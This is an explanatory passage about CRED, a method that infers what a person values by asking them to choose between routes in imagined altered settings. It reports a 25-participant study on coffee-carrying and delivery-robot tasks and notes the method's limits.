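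Sometimes an agent can't distinguish between two explanations by asking about the present surroundings. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether Alice dislikes grass or long routes, and every grassy route in her neighbourhood is also long. Whichever paved route she chooses, both explanations fit. The robot could instead show her an imaginary map on which the short route crosses grass, and ask which route she would take.

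*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of question. Its program keeps a range of estimates of how much a person values each feature. It samples several quite different possibilities from that range, works out the best route under each, and finds the pair of routes whose comparison would most reduce its uncertainty. It repeats this in different imagined settings, for example by changing a road's surface from grass to gravel, and selects the setting that gives the most informative pair. The person only has to say which route they prefer.

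In a test of this approach, 25 people answered six questions for each task and method. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The results table shows the median correlation between the inferred reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | CRED | Random routes in randomly altered settings | Routes based on the current best guess, in one setting |
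|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead over the random routes in the coffee task was not statistically reliable, but the other differences were. Participants also found its questions easier to answer and reported less mental effort. However, CRED needs more computation because it has to search through settings as well as routes.

Economists need variation in prices and in which products are available to infer preferences. The robot can create similar variation by asking about imagined situations, without waiting for them to occur. It could ask Alice to choose between two flats that differ only in whether they allow cats, a comparison that ten years of photographs couldn't supply. CRED starts by treating every possible preference as equally likely, but Tung and colleagues note that it could start from existing knowledge instead.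 The state of a room could provide that knowledge, and the robot could first ask about features the person may not have controlled.

The study doesn't show how well people answer when they don't already know what they want. Tung and colleagues told participants which surfaces and objects to avoid, to have a true reward to compare with. Alice has no such instructions about cats, and after ten years under her lease she may have to guess what she wants.
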